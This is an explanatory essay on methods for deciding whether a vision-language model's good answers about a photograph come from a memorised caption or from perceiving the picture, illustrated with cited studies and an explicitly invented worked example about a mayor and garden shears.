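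The values of $q$ from text experiments don't carry over. In those experiments the model receives the exact beginning of the training text. In a test with a picture, it receives a photograph and a question, and has to write the beginning itself. The chance of recall is then a sum over all possible openings $o$:

$$q = \sum_o P(o)\,P(\text{caption} \mid o)$$

Suppose a model begins its description with "President Barack Obama" in 10% of runs, and recites the caption in half of those. In the other 90% it begins with "Several men in suits" and never recites the caption. Overall, $q$ is 5%, but after the right opening it is 50%. A stored caption could therefore produce a good answer in one run and a vague one in the next.

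Small changes to an opening can stop a text model from reciting a passage it has memorised. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example using the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel. When the researchers changed "Dursley" to "Weasley", or "proud to say" to "glad to say", the model wrote a new sentence instead of the one in the book.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues asked 16 open models factual questions, without pictures, and supplied the first token of the right answer. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. It corrected about two thirds of the errors where the model had ranked the right first token second to fifth, but less than a third of those where the token had ranked below the top thousand.

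Part of this gain comes from the hint itself, since anyone who knows that an Olympic host city begins with "P" might guess Paris. To control for this, the researchers compared right first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and to which the model gave about the same probability. Four models continued more confidently after the right token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the models held some extra information about the right answer, but the effect was modest, and the test covered short facts rather than captions.

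An investigator can do the same with a photograph by supplying the caption's first few words and counting how often the rest follows. The investigator should also test new photographs and their captions, because an opening such as "President Barack Obama" makes many captions easier to complete.

A model tuned to be helpful will often reword a stored caption, so it is more useful to look for near copies and distinctive facts than for exact matches. There is also no typical value of $q$ for web captions to compare a result with.

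### What each explanation predicts

At least five explanations could account for a mix of good and poor answers, and the table shows what each predicts. "Reworded caption" refers to the test in which the model fills in a missing word, and "no picture" to runs in which the model gets only the question.

| Explanation | Repeats | Caption search | Reworded caption | Altered picture | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
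| Real perception with sampling noise | Wording varies, and errors concern details that are hard to see | May or may not find a caption | No loss of accuracy | Good answers follow the change | Correct details disappear |
| Caption recalled in some runs | Good answers share rare wording or facts, and poor ones lack them | Finds a copy older than the model | Accuracy falls | Some answers keep the old detail | Caption usually disappears, unless the question triggers it |
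| Prior knowledge of the subject | The usual answer recurs | May or may not find a caption | No loss of accuracy | The usual answer remains, even for new pictures | Disappears unless the question names the subject |
| Guessing from the question | Plausible answers, right when the guess happens to fit | May or may not find a caption | No loss of accuracy | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same |
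| Faulty input | A few answers describe something else entirely | May or may not find a caption | No loss of accuracy | Good answers follow the change, bad ones don't | Answers resemble the bad ones |

Repeated runs alone can't separate these explanations, because errors that recur across runs can come from perception as well as from prior knowledge. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) describes a test in which models followed paths in a picture and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on the same picture, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for chance to explain this.

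Altering the picture is more informative, but a model that keeps the old answer hasn't necessarily recalled a caption. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced a public figure's face with an artificial one in 132 versions of famous photographs. When asked who was in the picture, one model still named the missing person in 72.7% of its answers. A person who knew the photograph might do the same, since the clothes, the setting and the other people remain. The result shows that the models recognised the scene, but they could have learned it from many copies and articles without storing any one caption.

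Recognising a photograph also seems to interfere with examining it. Kimi-K3, a large open model, could tell the new face from the original in 55 of 119 cases when it saw only the faces. It still judged the complete photograph authentic in 35 of those 55 cases.

In a related test, the researchers added a person to the edge of a photograph. They then cropped out the familiar scene, leaving the added person, and told the model which event the photograph showed. All 21 models that usually recognised the scenes, and had caught at least a tenth of the fakes, identified more of the added people than they had in the full photographs. The gains were often small, with Kimi-K3 going from about 5 to 12 of 145. A close-up is still a useful addition to the tests in the table, because it can reduce the influence of memory and make the detail easier to see.

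### A worked case

This example is invented, including the people, places and results. A press photograph shows a mayor reopening a footbridge in the rain. She is cutting the ribbon with garden shears while a boy holds an umbrella over her. The published caption reads, "Mayor Ines Halloran reopens the Tannery Footbridge in Orrin on 14 March 2019 with garden shears borrowed from a ferryman."

An investigator asks a model "What is happening in this picture?" 20 times. In 12 runs, the model correctly describes the ribbon, the shears and the boy. In the other eight, it says the mayor is holding flowers. The service reports the same number of input tokens every time, so the picture probably reached the model in every run.

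The investigator should sort the answers into good and poor using only what is visible in the photograph. If they were judged against the caption, any answer that resembled it would count as good, and the good answers would seem to come from the caption even if they didn't.

The ferryman is a good sign of recall because nobody could guess that detail from the picture. The shears are useful because prior knowledge of ribbon-cutting would suggest scissors. If someone edits the picture to replace the shears with scissors and the model still reports shears, that knowledge can't explain the answer.

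Here are two possible sets of results:

| Check | Points to memorisation | Points to unstable perception |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers that mention the ferryman | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Poor answers that mention the ferryman | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Shears edited into scissors, model still reports shears | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Close-up of the mayor's hands, model reports shears | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
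| Original caption with "ferryman" hidden, model supplies it | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reworded captions with "ferryman" hidden, model supplies it | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| No picture, model mentions shears | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In the first set, the model has learned something about this event from text. All nine mentions of the ferryman are in good answers. If the mentions were spread at random over the 20 answers, this would happen about one time in 760, so recall is evidently associated with good answers.

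The model may still recall the caption and get the shears from it, or it may see the shears first and then recall the caption. In the second case, the variation between runs would come from perception. But the model reports shears in half the runs on the edited picture, which has none, so it doesn't need to see them. The close-up is further evidence, because the model rarely identifies the shears once the rest of the scene is gone. Recall is therefore the better explanation of the good answers, and the poor ones are based on what the model makes of the picture without it.

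The model also does much better with the original caption than with reworded ones, which suggests that it has stored the wording. But it supplies "ferryman" for six of the reworded captions, so it has learned the fact to some extent too, perhaps from a news report.

In the second set, the good answers describe only what is in the picture, and they change to match the edit. The model succeeds almost every time with the close-up, so the shears are probably near the limit of what it can make out at full size. This resembles the autism study by Li, Ruan and colleagues, where labels changed for videos near the cut-off.

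Recall could still contribute a little. If the model had a 14% chance of mentioning the ferryman in each run, it would leave the ferryman out of all 20 runs about 5% of the time. So if the model usually mentions the ferryman when it recalls the caption, recall might explain two or three of the 12 good answers, but not most of them.

The runs without a picture don't separate the two cases, because the model may need the photograph to recall the caption.

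### Why shared phrases prove little

Suppose the good answers never mention the ferryman, but several say that the mayor "reopens the footbridge". The caption uses almost the same words, but so would most accurate descriptions of the picture.

Models often write phrases that are already on the web. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models answering ordinary requests produce moderately long strings of existing web text more often than human writers do. In extreme cases, nearly the whole answer matched text online, often in pieces from several pages. A search for a model's phrases will therefore nearly always find a match.

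Long matches are much stronger evidence of memorisation than short ones. In Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues' test on Wikipedia, some of the ten-token matches could be luck. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the passages thought to be unseen, and that 0.04% came from one passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

Press captions also follow templates, such as a name, an action, a place and a date. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes texts that a model can rebuild from a template, texts that it recites because they occur many times in training, and rarer texts that it recalls after seeing them only a few times. A model that knows the template, recognises the mayor and reads "Tannery Footbridge" on a sign could write most of the caption without having seen that caption before, but no template would supply the ferryman.

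An investigator's prompting can also produce a false match. Some researchers search for a short prompt that makes a model output a famous quotation, and treat success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did this with Llama 2 13B and a line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But the method worked equally well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. An investigator who tries many questions until one brings out the caption should spend the same effort on a new photograph.

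### Results that rise and fall together

Treating the tests as independent when they aren't can overstate the evidence that the model recalled the caption. Suppose one result is five times as likely if the model recalled the caption as if it didn't, and another is four times as likely. Starting from even odds, the two results raise the odds of recall to 20 to 1, a probability of 95%, if they are independent under each explanation. If the second result always follows from the first, the odds are only 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

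The tests overlap in practice. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that when a model's answer stays the same under small changes to the picture, it also tends to do so when the question changes. Most of this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the model's confidence. A model with very high confidence in an answer will keep it under both kinds of change, whether that confidence comes from a clear view, a stored caption or general knowledge.

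Some of the overlap comes from how the investigator works. If the edited photograph has an odd smudge, all 20 runs share that flaw. The comparison of wording depends on the caption search, so if the search finds the wrong caption, both tests fail. An investigator who looks through the 12 good answers for any resemblance to the caption will probably find one. It is better to choose the telling details before reading the answers, use several different edits and test some details in a fresh set of runs.

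### When the verdict is "undetermined"

Whether the model has stored the caption is a separate question from whether the caption explains the variation, and an investigator may be able to answer only one of them. If one good answer out of 12 mentions the ferryman, the model has almost certainly learned about the event from text, but the other 11 answers may have come from the picture.

Sometimes the wording of a description can't show whether the model recalled a caption or read the picture. If the published caption had been "A mayor opens a footbridge with garden shears", every word would describe something visible, so the model would write much the same thing either way. The edited picture and the close-up might still show which it did, but if the edit looks unnatural and the close-up is too blurred, the right conclusion is "undetermined".

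The same is true of results that fall between the two sets in the table. Suppose that nobody can find a caption, the model reports shears in four of 20 runs after the edit, and the close-up makes no difference. The four answers could come from a memorised text, from errors in recognising what the picture shows, or from traces of the shears that the editor left behind.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues count a text as memorised if it scores above the level that unseen texts reach. They make no claim about a text that scores below that level, because the model may have stored it in a way that the prompt doesn't bring out.

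More runs can sometimes settle the matter. If the model doesn't mention the ferryman in any of 59 runs, the investigator can rule out a 5% chance of a mention per run with 95% confidence. More runs can't help if the picture and the caption contain the same information. In that case, the investigator needs a better edit or a different photograph.
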